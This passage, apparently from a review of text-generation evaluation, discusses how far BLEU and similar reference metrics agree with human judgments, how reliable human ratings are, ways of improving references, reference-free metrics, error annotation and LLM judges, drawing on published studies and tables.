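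The result on errors is weaker than the result on time, because the programs' error rates did not differ significantly, which left little for any metric to predict. Reading and identification times did differ significantly between programs, but the similarity scores didn't explain those differences.

Human ratings matched readers' performance better on a similar task. According to Reiter and Belz, a 2009 study by Gatt, Belz and Kow found that readers identified the right item more often when people had rated the content of a program's descriptions as more adequate. The correlation was strong and highly significant. The raters evidently noticed something about the content that comparison with human descriptions had not captured, although the two studies did not compare the same set of programs.

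### What 34 papers found about BLEU

Single studies of this size can't settle the matter, so Reiter collected them systematically for a 2018 review. In June 2017 he searched the titles in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for terms such as "metric validity" and "human correlation". He kept studies that reported a correlation between BLEU and human evaluation for at least five programs or five texts. This left 284 correlations from 34 papers.

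For NLG, BLEU scores correlated poorly with human judgments of both whole systems and individual texts. For machine translation, the correlations were also poor for individual texts but mostly medium or high for whole systems. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for quick checks while developing translation systems, its original purpose. He found no support for using it to evaluate other kinds of system or individual texts, or as the main evidence that a new method works.

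Even in translation, results varied widely under what should have been similar conditions. Ten papers reported on WMT, an annual evaluation of translation programs, and each compared BLEU with human rankings for news translated between German and English:

| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
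| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

A developer who relied on the 2013 figure for English to German would have been badly misled a year later. Reiter infers that the correlation depends on the programs, reference texts and rating method, which makes it hard to predict whether BLEU will work on a new problem.

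Only one of the 34 papers, Belz and Gatt's, compared BLEU scores for whole programs with readers' performance on a task, and all its correlations were low or negative. None of the papers observed people using a system for their own purposes. The review relied on a title search, which misses relevant papers, and one person did the screening. Reiter read several papers that colleagues said he had missed and found them consistent with his main conclusions. He did not add them because hand-picked additions would have defeated the purpose of a fixed search.

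Some of the variation may come from the kinds of program being evaluated. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in MT Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn describe two cases in which BLEU greatly underestimated a translation system's quality. They also show that a single translation typically has millions of variations with the same BLEU score, some much worse than others. Reiter could not test whether BLEU is biased against particular technologies, because many papers did not say how the programs worked.

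### Why BLEU's correlations rose

The figures for translation from German to English roughly doubled over the decade, although BLEU hardly changed. Reiter (2018), in *BLEU-Human Correlation is Increasing*, found the same trend across all the translation studies in his review. The exception was 2002, when the two correlations in the original BLEU paper, 0.99 and 0.96, gave the highest median of any year. He offers three possible explanations:

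- Human evaluations improved, so they contain less random noise.
- Translation programs improved, and BLEU may work best on programs of middling quality.
- Researchers abandoned methods that BLEU scores unfairly, because they could not publish or get funding for them.

The last possibility would mean that BLEU's apparent success was partly due to its own influence. If programs that readers like but that get low BLEU scores disappear from the field, the correlation between BLEU and readers' judgments rises even though the metric hasn't improved.

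Reiter left the question open, but his data count somewhat against the first explanation. Less noise in the ratings should have raised the correlations for individual texts at least as much as those for whole programs, which already average over many ratings, but he found no improvement for individual texts. A reader of his post suggested that human translators increasingly start from machine output, so their references look more like the programs' translations. In that case, the rise in correlation would be due more to changes in the references than to the quality of the metric.

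Part of the apparent rise may also come from a change in the correlation measure. The WMT papers in the table used rank correlation until 2013 and Pearson's coefficient from 2014. One very bad program can sharply raise Pearson's coefficient, as in the first weather study, but has only a limited effect on rank correlation.

### Reference metrics in 2026

Most of these studies predate large language models. The evidence from 2026 comes mainly from other kinds of text, but metrics that count shared words do no better there. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared metrics with human ratings on four collections, using Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of the scores themselves.

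| Texts | Number | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, first collection | 534 | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| Peer reviews, second collection | 165 | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Summaries | 800 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Answers to medical questions | 400 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In the first collection of reviews, texts that shared more words with the reference tended to receive lower ratings. BERTScore was little better than the older metrics, except on summaries.

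These correlations are for individual texts, where reference metrics have always done worst, so they are not comparable with the figures of 0.8 and above for whole programs. Xu and colleagues also did not test data-to-text. On the same four collections, large language models that judged the texts against references reached correlations between 0.21 and 0.63, so the references contained useful information that counting n-grams did not extract. This is a point in favour of references, although judging peer reviews and medical answers mostly requires comparing arguments and facts stated in words, while judging forecasts also involves comparing what was selected from a table of numbers.

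### Whether ratings are any better

Defenders of metrics can reply that human ratings are unreliable too, so a low correlation may result from disagreement among readers. Belz and Reiter's own data partly support this. NIST predicted the average opinion of the experienced readers slightly better (0.82) than a single experienced reader did (0.80), and much better than a single inexperienced reader did (0.50). Belz and Reiter concluded that an evaluator with high-quality references but only one or two experts may get more accurate results from NIST than from the experts.

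Raters often disagree, and their disagreement is hard to remove. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) examined 135 papers with human evaluations from NLG conferences between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 reported how much the raters agreed. Average scores on the most common versions of kappa and similar statistics were between 0.40 and 0.62, below the 0.67 that a widely used scale sets as the minimum for reliable data.

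The same three researchers had tried to raise agreement between raters in an earlier project on programs that write questions about a paragraph, described in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018). They rewrote their instructions after each of several trial rounds, but in the last round agreement among the seven raters was still below 0.67 on every criterion and only 0.11 on the worst. Some raters marked a question down for asking "what city" instead of "which city". Another question, about how many "Time incarnations" a "Lord" can have, made sense only to those who knew the television series *Doctor Who*. The researchers attribute such disagreements to differences in taste, knowledge, assumptions, reasoning and attention to detail, and argue that forcing raters to agree would hide real differences between readers.

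These reasons are much like the reasons experts write different texts from the same data, but the two kinds of variation affect an evaluation differently. If one rater is always stricter than another, they will rarely give the same score but may still put the texts in the same order. In a collection of 5,822 image captions that Amidei and colleagues reanalysed, three experts had a kappa of only 0.52, yet their gamma, which measures whether they ordered the captions in the same way, was 0.98 out of 1. Gamma ignores ties and tends to run high, so 0.98 overstates their agreement. But a strict rater does no harm to a comparison if they score each program the same number of times, whereas a reference writer's habits raise the scores of programs that share them.

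Random noise in the ratings lowers their correlation with metric scores. If half the variance in a set of ratings were noise, even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.71 with them. Such noise would explain weak correlations on individual texts better than weak correlations on whole programs, because averaging over many texts removes much of it.

It does not explain the pattern in the second weather study. The same 14 readers rated clarity and accuracy, and their accuracy ratings separated more pairs of sources than their clarity ratings did. The accuracy ratings contained a usable signal that the metrics did not capture. The same is true of the 2026 comparison, in which other methods agreed far more with the ratings that BLEU and ROUGE failed to predict.

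A more serious weakness of ratings is that careless readers stop noticing problems with content when the texts are fluent. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 people recruited online to say whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. For texts by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and agreement between them was close to zero. Clark and colleagues analysed 150 of the participants' explanations and found that 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. Showing people examples with explanations beforehand raised accuracy only to about 55%. Guessing who wrote a text is not the same as judging its quality, but current models write far more fluently than GPT-3, so readers are probably more tempted now to judge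 texts by their form.

Ratings can also fail to separate systems that differ greatly in sophistication. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, start from a study in which people could not distinguish the referring expressions of the best neural models from those of a simple rule-based system or from the human originals. The simple system may have been as good, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the result came from relying on ratings alone, so they add a task for the participants.

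## Whether more or better references repair the measure

Reusing references costs less than collecting readers' judgments, so developers have good reason to try to improve the references. A change may reduce the random error that comes from who happened to write each reference, the systematic error that favours programs that write like a typical expert, or neither.

### More references

If a reference is only one of many good texts, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. Doddington (2002) and Turian and colleagues (2003), both cited by van der Lee and colleagues, tested this in machine translation and found that extra references did not substantially improve the correlation between metrics and human judgments.

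Other researchers did find a benefit from extra references. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, cite a 2013 estimate by Bojar and colleagues that, for BLEU, six or seven references for each of 100 to 200 sentences were about as useful as one reference for each of 3,000. By that estimate, extra references can replace extra sentences and reduce the total number of translations needed from 3,000 to between 600 and 1,400. This may also explain the early results, because a large test set has little random error left for extra references to remove.

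Zouhar and Bojar's own test used single sentences, where random error is largest. Translators at four skill levels had each translated the same English news into Czech. For each metric, they calculated Kendall's tau with human ratings, a correlation that depends only on how often two measures put a pair of texts in the same order. Averaged over six metrics, tau was 0.154 with the most useful single translation as the reference and 0.166 with all four. Gains continued up to about seven references and were negligible after that.

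For summaries, the effect of adding references depended on which programs were evaluated. In *References Matter*, rankings of programs generally became more stable with more references, although ROUGE needed five to ten summaries of each news article to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. For 16 programs from 2017 to 2019, extra references also improved the correlation with human ratings of individual summaries. For four large language models, tested on a different collection, extra references left that correlation unchanged or lowered it slightly. The models' average ratings were all above 4 out of 5, which left little difference in quality for any metric to detect.

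Findings from translation may not carry over to tasks that leave the writer more freedom. *One Reference or Many?* (Chitale, Shetye et al., 2026) measured how much the references for a single input differ in meaning. On its scale, 0 means the references are identical and 1 means they differ as much as references drawn at random from the whole task. Translation scored 0.15, peer reviews of a scientific paper 0.61 and dialogue 0.92. The paper did not measure data-to-text, but reports in which experts choose which events to include probably score higher than translation, and so need more references to cover the same share of acceptable texts.

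Using more writers reduces random error, and pooling their texts, as BLEU does, also removes some systematic error. Neither corrects a bad habit that most of the writers share.

### Paraphrases from a language model

Few projects can pay experts for ten references per input. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite a single human reference in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure, using synonyms or making the style more formal. They scored each generated text against every version and kept the highest score. In one example, a program translated a Chinese sentence as "My favorite fruit is apple, while hers beloved is banana". The reference used "most loved" instead, and the translation's BLEU score was 0.014. Adding three paraphrases of the reference raised the score to 0.251.

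They tested the method on translations that experts had rated for a 2022 evaluation:

| | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on single sentences, one reference | 0.145 | 0.356 |
| Correlation on single sentences, with ten paraphrases | 0.194 | 0.368 |
| Pairs of programs in the right order, one reference | 71.5% | 82.8% |
| Pairs of programs in the right order, with ten paraphrases | 77.7% | 83.9% |

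BLEU gained much more from the paraphrases than COMET did, a neural metric trained on human ratings. But BLEU with eleven references was still less accurate than COMET with one. Tang and colleagues suggest that the most cost-effective number of references is probably no more than 20.

Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* that automatic paraphrases generally improve BLEU. The gains were slight even with human paraphrases written to be as varied as possible, so they suspect that BLEU can't make good use of several references. They were surprised that faithfulness to the original meaning seemed to matter less than variety. When scoring single sentences, paraphrases that a program had sampled fairly freely worked better than the human ones. For matching n-grams, a reference is useful if it contains words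 that a good text might use, even if the reference is inaccurate.

*BLEUBERI* (2025) used language models' complete answers to users' instructions as references. BLEU agreed more closely with people's preferences as the researchers added more of these answers, especially when a stronger model had written them.

Paraphrasing references reduces the systematic error that comes from wording, but not the error that comes from content, because each paraphrase keeps the original writer's choices about what to include. If a forecaster left out wind gusts, ten paraphrases of that forecast will leave them out too.

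Tang and colleagues also warn that their instructions may fail in specialised fields, where rewriting a technical term can make a reference inaccurate. In a wind forecast, replacing "backing" with "turning" would lose the direction of the turn, and replacing "by evening" with "in the evening" might move the change by several hours. GPT-3.5 classified 94.6% of their paraphrases of general text as keeping the meaning. Removing the rest hardly changed the results, because a bad paraphrase rarely gives the highest score.

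### Comparing forecasts as lists of facts

The Aberdeen group tried ignoring wording altogether. They thought it would be difficult to compare SumTime's forecasts with the professionals' as texts, because the forecasters expressed the same things in so many ways. Sripada and colleagues therefore used a parser to turn each forecast into a list of tuples, which are fixed sequences of values. A tuple held a time, the bottom and top of the speed range, a direction in degrees and any modifier, such as gusts. The forecast for 25 October 2000 became four tuples, none with a modifier:

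| Forecaster's phrase | Time | Speed (knots) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSW 12-16 | 00:00 | 12 to 16 | 202.5° |
| BACKING ESE 16-20 IN THE MORNING | 06:00 | 16 to 20 | 112.5° |
| BACKING NE EARLY AFTERNOON | 15:00 | 16 to 20 | 45° |
| THEN NNW 24-28 LATE EVENING | midnight | 24 to 28 | 337.5° |

SumTime produced its own tuples from the same data, and the researchers collected the cases where the two lists differed substantially. The lists matched well in about 85% of cases, mainly on days of routine weather. The researchers could make the matching rules stricter or looser, so this figure depends partly on how large a difference they allowed.

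Comparing tuples doesn't penalize a program for writing "easing" where the forecaster wrote "decreasing", so most of the error from wording disappears. Some remains because the parser has to assign a time to each phrase. On 25 October no row of the data matched "early afternoon", so the 15:00 presumably came from a fixed rule for that phrase. A fixed rule for "by evening" would usually be six hours off for either F3 or F4.

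The full error from content remains, because the output is still compared with only one forecaster's choice of events. For 15:00 that day the model predicted a wind from the east-northeast, but the forecaster wrote "NE". A program that reported the model's value would differ from the reference by 22.5 degrees, and we can't tell from the tuples whether the forecaster was correcting the model or made a mistake. In Reiter and Belz's second experiment, readers thought SumTime's content was more accurate than the forecasters', so a mismatch can be due to an error in the reference.

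The method is more useful for finding forecasts to inspect than for scoring. Sripada and colleagues learned more from reading the 15% that differed than from the percentage. The method also requires language simple enough for a small parser to handle, like that of wind forecasts. A doctor's remark that someone had probably started dopamine would not fit into such a tuple.

### Weighting facts by how many writers report them

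To avoid relying on one person's choice of content, an evaluator can ask several people to summarise the same input and count how many of them report each fact. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced this approach, the pyramid method, in 2004. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, in *The Pyramid Method*, start from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good. The method has five steps:

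1. Several people summarise the same material.
2. Annotators divide the summaries into content units, which are short pieces of information, and treat different wordings of a fact as the same unit.
3. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it. A few units have high weights and many have low ones, which is why the method is called a pyramid.
4. An annotator marks the units that appear in the generated summary and adds up their weights.
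5. The evaluator divides this total by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach.

The facts that four people reported about Philippine Airlines can serve as an example, if they are treated as the whole pyramid. Suppose that two programs each report three of them:

| Fact | Weight | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline owed about $2 billion | 4 | yes | yes |
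| It stopped flying for about two weeks | 4 | yes | no |
| The pilots went on strike | 3 | no | yes |
| Cathay Pacific might invest | 2 | yes | no |
| 5,000 workers lost their jobs | 1 | no | yes |
| Total | | 10 | 8 |

The best possible total for three facts is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so program A scores 10/11, or 0.91, and program B scores 8/11, or 0.73. Program A gets moderate credit for the Cathay Pacific fact, but would get none against a single reference whose author had left it out. Summaries with different content can also score the same, as would one that reported only the debt and the strike and one that reported only the shutdown and the strike.

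Having annotators match content units by meaning removes error caused by differences in wording, and drawing those units from several writers' summaries reduces random error because no single writer sets the standard. But if content units behave like factoids, a stable ranking of individual texts would need 20 to 30 reference summaries. Annotators must also read every generated text, so developers lose the free daily score that made reference metrics attractive.

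Popularity among the writers still determines what counts as important, so the systematic error in content remains. If program A added a true and useful fact that none of the four writers had mentioned, its total would stay at 10 while the best possible total rose to 13, so its score would fall from 0.91 to 0.77.

The same thing could happen with the wind forecasts for 6 October 2000. Only one of the three meteorologists reported that the wind would become variable and drop below 5 knots by midnight, so that event would have a weight of 1 out of 3. The spreadsheet method's text reported a similar event and would get little credit for it, although readers rated that method highly for accuracy.

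### Merging several references into one

Several writers' texts can also be merged into a single reference. Chitale and colleagues studied this as a way to train models, but their results also show how merging affects a reference standard. For each of 36,537 scientific papers, a program merged all the peer reviews into one, keeping every distinct point and stating shared points once. When reviewers contradicted each other, it kept the claim with the most support.

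The researchers trained one copy of a model on the merged reviews and another on the separate reviews. They then scored both copies' reviews with ROUGE-1, which counts single words, against each kind of reference (scores out of 100):

| | Trained on separate reviews | Trained on merged reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against separate reviews | 47.8 | 37.0 |
| Recall against separate reviews | 39.1 | 50.3 |
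| Combined score against separate reviews | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| Combined score against merged reviews | 40.3 | 57.0 |

The combined score (F1) is a kind of average of precision and recall. The model trained on merged reviews wrote longer texts that covered more of what the reviewers said but matched any one review less closely. Its F1 lead was less than one point when the references were the separate reviews and almost 17 points when they were the merged ones. The outputs were the same in both comparisons, so the change in its lead comes entirely from the choice of reference.

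Thirty machine learning researchers ranked reviews from four models. The model trained on merged reviews had the best average rank, 1.70, compared with 2.98 for the model trained on separate reviews. But the researchers ranked the reviews by how well they covered the original reviewers' points, which merging is designed to improve. Chitale and colleagues did not test whether the longer reviews from the model trained on merged reviews were more useful to the papers' authors.

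Merging references discards the number of writers who made each point, which the pyramid method relies on. It also discards the minority view in a disagreement, even if the minority was right. Chitale and colleagues note that merging does not check whether a point is correct, so one reviewer's mistake can survive if nobody contradicted it. Merging also loses the writers' decisions about what to leave out. A merged forecast for 6 October would include every event that any meteorologist mentioned and would be longer than anything they would have sent to an oil rig. A program that wrote a forecast of normal length would score lower on recall against it.

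Merging therefore reduces the random error that comes from using one writer, but it adds a systematic error in favour of long texts.

### Changing the style of the references

Human translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the original, a style linguists call translationese. When references are written this way, a program that translates phrase by phrase matches more n-grams than one that writes natural sentences. Adding more translators doesn't help, because most have the same habit.

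Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tried to remove this bias by having linguists rewrite the German references for a 2019 translation evaluation. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists made few changes and the metric scores stayed almost the same. The researchers then told them to change as much as possible without altering the meaning.

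One test used three versions of an English-to-German translation program. The first learned only from pairs of original and translated sentences. The other two also learned from ordinary German text, which makes the output more natural. The second version had another program rewrite its translations, and the third used back-translation, in which a program translates German text into English to create extra training pairs.

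| | Sentence pairs only | With rewriting | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (out of 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, rewritten references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the original references, BLEU gave the highest score to the program that people rated lowest. With the rewritten ones, it ranked all three programs in the same order as people did. A random order would match one time in six, and the BLEU scores differ by very little, so this test proves little by itself. But the rewritten references also did better in larger comparisons. Across all 22 programs in the 2019 evaluation, tau between BLEU and human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and for the 2018 evaluation it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

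The researchers examined which four-word sequences in the best program's output matched the references, counting punctuation marks as words. With the original references, the most common match was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the rewritten ones, the most common matches were specific to the news stories, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". These matches are rarer, which is why the scores are so low, but they are better evidence of whether the translation is correct.

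The rewritten references made a better standard than the originals, even though people rated them slightly lower for accuracy (81.8 against 85.3). Freitag and colleagues suspect the ratings were lower because raters find a translation easier to judge when it follows the structure of the source. Adding the rewritten references to the originals worked less well than replacing them. With two standard translations and a rewritten version of each, tau was only 0.75, because most of the matches still came from the standard translations.

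One of Zouhar and Bojar's results seems to contradict this. Translation scholars produced the most expensive of their four Czech translations, restructuring sentences to make them sound natural. It was a less useful reference than an ordinary high-quality professional translation, with an average tau of 0.147 against 0.154. Zouhar and Bojar explain that the programs' output still followed the English closely, so it matched the restructured sentences less often.

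The two studies used different tests, which may account for the disagreement. Zouhar and Bojar scored single sentences, and a reference with few matches makes each score very noisy. Freitag and colleagues scored whole programs on 1,997 sentences, where most of that noise averages out and the smaller bias becomes visible. If this explanation is right, rewriting a reference reduces systematic error but adds random error, so it is worth doing only for large tests.

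Very poor references are harmful. The least useful of the four Czech translations, which consisted largely of corrected output from one of the evaluated programs, had an average tau of 0.129. When professional translators revised it, tau rose by 0.025, while revising the scholars' version added only 0.002. Zouhar and Bojar conclude that evaluators should avoid the cheapest references and divide their budget between quality and quantity.

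*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) reports a test that gradually replaced references, each with three random sentences from its source document. ROUGE was sensitive to the damage, and combining it with a metric that uses no references made it more robust.

Rewriting references is harder to apply to data-to-text generation. A forecaster who reworded a forecast as much as possible would have to drop the conventional phrases that people on oil rigs know, and the new version would still report the same events.

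### When programs write as well as the experts

A reference is useful only while texts closer to it are better. Once a program writes as well as the reference's author, a better text and a worse one can be equally far from the reference. Belz and Reiter saw early signs of this in 2006, when experienced readers preferred SumTime's wording to that of the original forecasts, which the references closely followed.

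Large language models can now write short summaries that people rate about as highly as human-written ones. In *References Matter*, three master's students rated nine summaries of each of 48 documents, five written by people and one by each of four language models, without knowing who had written them. They scored the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Across the four models and four criteria, the models scored above the human average in nine of 16 comparisons and tied in one. The students picked each human summary as the best for its document 9% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. Picking at random would give 11%. The models' lead is small, and two of the four scored clearly lower than the humans for consistency, but human summaries of this quality are a poor standard for judging the models.

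Human writers did better on longer texts. For *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,302 human-written Chinese texts, from fiction to contracts, and had experts compare each with three texts that language models wrote to the same instructions. The experts preferred a model's text in 137 cases (10.5%), and the researchers used those texts as the references instead. The human texts had an advantage because the researchers had already used a language model to remove the weaker ones. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experts would probably prefer current models' texts more often.

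If models sometimes write better references, an evaluator could let them write all of them. Feng and colleagues tested this with large language models (LLMs) as judges. They gave the judges a reference written by a person or by one of three models, and measured how well the judges' scores for the programs correlated with human ratings. Each judge scored texts in three ways, using a simple request, a detailed rubric, and the researchers' own method, which scores separate aspects of a text and combines the scores with explicit weights.

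| Judge and method | Human reference | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, simple | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek, weighted aspects | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini, simple | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Gemini, rubric | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Gemini, weighted aspects | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

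Feng and colleagues conclude that human references give significantly higher agreement, but their figures don't support this. Human references came first in only two of the six rows of their table, and the four column averages are almost the same (0.60, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.60). Which reference worked best depended more on the judge. DeepSeek agreed better with people when it used references by o3-mini or Claude, while Gemini mostly did better with human ones. Each correlation covers only about ten programs, so many of these differences may be due to chance.

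Model-written references are cheap, so an evaluator can use many of them to reduce random error. But each model has its own habits, and in *References Matter* the models' summaries varied less than the human ones. If one model writes every reference, its habits appear in all of them, just as forecaster F3's would if F3 wrote every forecast. The problem is worse if that model is also being tested. Feng and colleagues used three models to write references, and all three were also among the programs to be evaluated.

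## Judging text without a reference

Even with many references, a program's score still depends on what particular writers chose to say. In data-to-text generation, the evaluator can avoid this by checking the text against the data. If a generated forecast contains an event that no expert reported, the evaluator can look it up. Reference-free evaluation uses only the input and the generated text. Some metrics still use a reference but correct it with the data.

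### Adding the data to the reference

WikiBio is a collection that pairs tables of facts about people with sentences about them from Wikipedia. Nobody wrote the sentences from the tables, so the two often diverge. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, had people compare them, and 62% of the reference texts contained information that was not in the table. The table for Michael Dahlquist, for example, lists his dates, birthplace and occupation but not his band. The reference gives his name and dates and adds that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". Three possible texts with different endings get these scores:

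| Words after "was a drummer" | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (none) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives its highest score to the only false text, whose ending copies the sentence structure of the reference. PARENT, the metric that Dhingra and colleagues propose, also compares each text with the table. For precision, each n-gram in the generated text earns

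credit = P + (1 − P) × w

P is the share of the n-gram's occurrences that match the reference, and w is the estimated probability that the table supports the n-gram. In the simplest version, w is the share of the n-gram's words that occur in the table. "Grateful Dead" gets no credit, while "from Seattle" gets 0.5 because the table contains "Seattle" but not "from". For recall, each n-gram of the reference is weighted by w, so a program is not penalized for leaving out "Silkworm". Recall also includes the share of the table that the text covers.

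Dhingra and colleagues tested the metric on 1,100 tables by asking crowd workers to choose between pairs of texts. Across four very different programs, this version of PARENT had a correlation of 0.91 with the workers' preferences, compared with 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 settings of one program, PARENT had 0.76 and BLEU 0.41, while ROUGE fell to −0.59. Four programs are very few, and the instructions favoured PARENT because they told workers to penalise any information from outside the table, even if it was true. On a second collection, where people had written the references from the data, the better of two versions of PARENT averaged 0.85 and BLEU 0.82. PARENT therefore helps most when the references are poor.

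The method suits tables whose entries are words a writer would reuse. In the wind data for 5 October 2000, the 06:00 row has a speed of 18 knots, but the forecaster wrote "16-20". The forecaster also used the word "backing", which is not in the table. Word matching would find little support for a correct forecast.

PARENT also treats every row of the table as equally worth mentioning. *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset where programs must describe a few highlighted cells of a table, changes the metric so that only those cells count towards the part of recall measured against the table. This works because someone has already chosen which cells to describe.

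### Marking mistakes by hand

An evaluator can do without a reference by asking people to find every mistake in a text. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) did this with basketball reports that three neural programs had written from game statistics. Three people who followed the sport marked the errors in each report, and a researcher kept those that at least two of them had found. Each error went into one of six categories: names, numbers, other words, context, statements they could not check, and anything else. A context error is literally true but misleading. For example, a report on the Memphis Grizzlies' best scorers continues "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", but Thomas scored those points for the other team.

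The 21 reports contained 418 errors, about 20 each. Annotators agreed on the type of error with a kappa of 0.79, well above the 0.40 to 0.62 typical of rating studies in NLG. The researchers had first corrected annotations that broke the instructions, which probably raised the agreement.

Marking a 300-word report cost about US$30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. Finding suitable people was also hard. Of 18 who took the qualifying test, ten made no effort, four failed and one passed but took no further work, which left three.

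Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, extended the work to 90 reports and checked the annotations. Four people reviewed the 796 errors that the annotators had not all marked identically. All four accepted 88% of them, and at least three accepted 95%. Three of the four were the original annotators, so the review was not fully independent. Each annotator alone had found 82% to 87% of the confirmed errors, and any two together had found at least 95%, so two annotators might be enough when money is short.

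Agreement is high partly because the annotators answer narrow questions, such as whether a player scored 30 points, that rarely depend on taste. They disagreed where the wording was vague, much as the forecasters did over "by evening". Some annotators thought a team's "frontcourt" meant three players and others two.

The annotators marked statements that were false in the real world, not statements that were missing from the program's data. If the data show only that the Grizzlies played at home, "in Memphis" is a reasonable inference and is an error only if the game was played elsewhere. This choice also matters for forecasting, because forecasters sometimes correct the computer model.

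Thomson and colleagues then applied the method to 40 reports by human writers, from the collection that researchers use as references for this task. They planted 355 mistakes to keep the annotators alert. The annotators found 94% of these, along with 63 real mistakes, or 1.58 per report. One writer gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34, and credited another player with a "game-high" 28 points although an opponent had scored 36. Others had apparently copied figures from the wrong row or column. A few of the 63 were closer to differences of opinion, such as calling a team "desperate" when it had won half its games.

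The neural programs, from 2017 to 2020, did far worse than the human writers, with 17 to 24 errors per report. But Thomson and Reiter had suggested that a published sports story should contain fewer than one error, and the human writers missed that target too. In the weather corpus, the evidence of writer error came from experts' comments, whereas here the errors were counted. A program that correctly gave 34 minutes would lose points against the reference that had the figure wrong.

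### Automatic checks

Marking errors by hand costs US$30 a report, so developers cannot do it after every change to a program. An older automatic check extracts facts from the generated text and looks them up in the data. When Thomson and Reiter compared it with their annotations, it found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it cannot detect other kinds. Two of the basketball programs had scored at least 0.87 out of 1 for precision on this check, but averaged 17 and 19 errors per report.

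*Generation Challenges* (2021) describes a competition to find better ways of detecting errors in generated reports. Teams trained on 60 annotated reports and were tested on 30 more. The best automatic entry found 69% of the errors, and 76% of the errors it reported were real. It found about half of the wrong words and none of the context errors. There were 84 errors, out of 622, that none of the three automatic entries found. Most of these involved more complex claims, such as that someone was the "only other" player on his team to reach double figures. A cheaper form of human checking, in which a program highlighted suspicious phrases and a person made the final decisions, did best. It found 84% of the errors, and 88% of the errors it reported were real.

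Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, survey similar metrics for all kinds of generated text and find that they are variations on a few ideas:

- Some learn from human ratings. A model trained on texts that people have rated predicts the rating of a new text from the text and its input.
- Others compare the text with the input. For example, a program writes questions about the text, answers them once from the text and once from the input, and checks whether the answers match.
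- Others rely on another generator. The metric measures how probable that generator finds the text, or uses the generator's own output as a substitute reference.

A trained metric needs many ratings, which few data-to-text projects have. It can also miss wrong numbers, the errors that data-to-text most needs it to catch. One study that Ito and colleagues cite found that COMET-QE, a trained metric for translation, was good at detecting wrong word order but not numbers that differed between the source and the translation. Comparison with the input depends on asking good questions, and does not detect clumsy or repetitive writing. A machine-written substitute reference has the same problem as an expert-written one, except that it reflects a machine's habits instead of a person's.

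### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare texts. The evaluator gives it the input, the generated text and a description of what to look for, and it returns a score and, if asked, an explanation. The evaluator can change the criteria just by changing the instructions.

The evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a common procedure. The judge sees the question, the reference and the generated answer, and gives 4 points for an exact match in meaning, 2 for a partial match and 0 for none. A second request presents the reference and the generated answer in the opposite order. The final score is the average of the two results divided by 4, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75.

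Judges that have a reference answer can agree closely with people when a question has one right answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems' memory, the judge's verdict matched the human label on 92.67% of 300 answers. But the people who labelled the answers also saw the reference, so this agreement shows that the judge compared answers with the reference much as people do. It doesn't show whether the reference was the only good answer.

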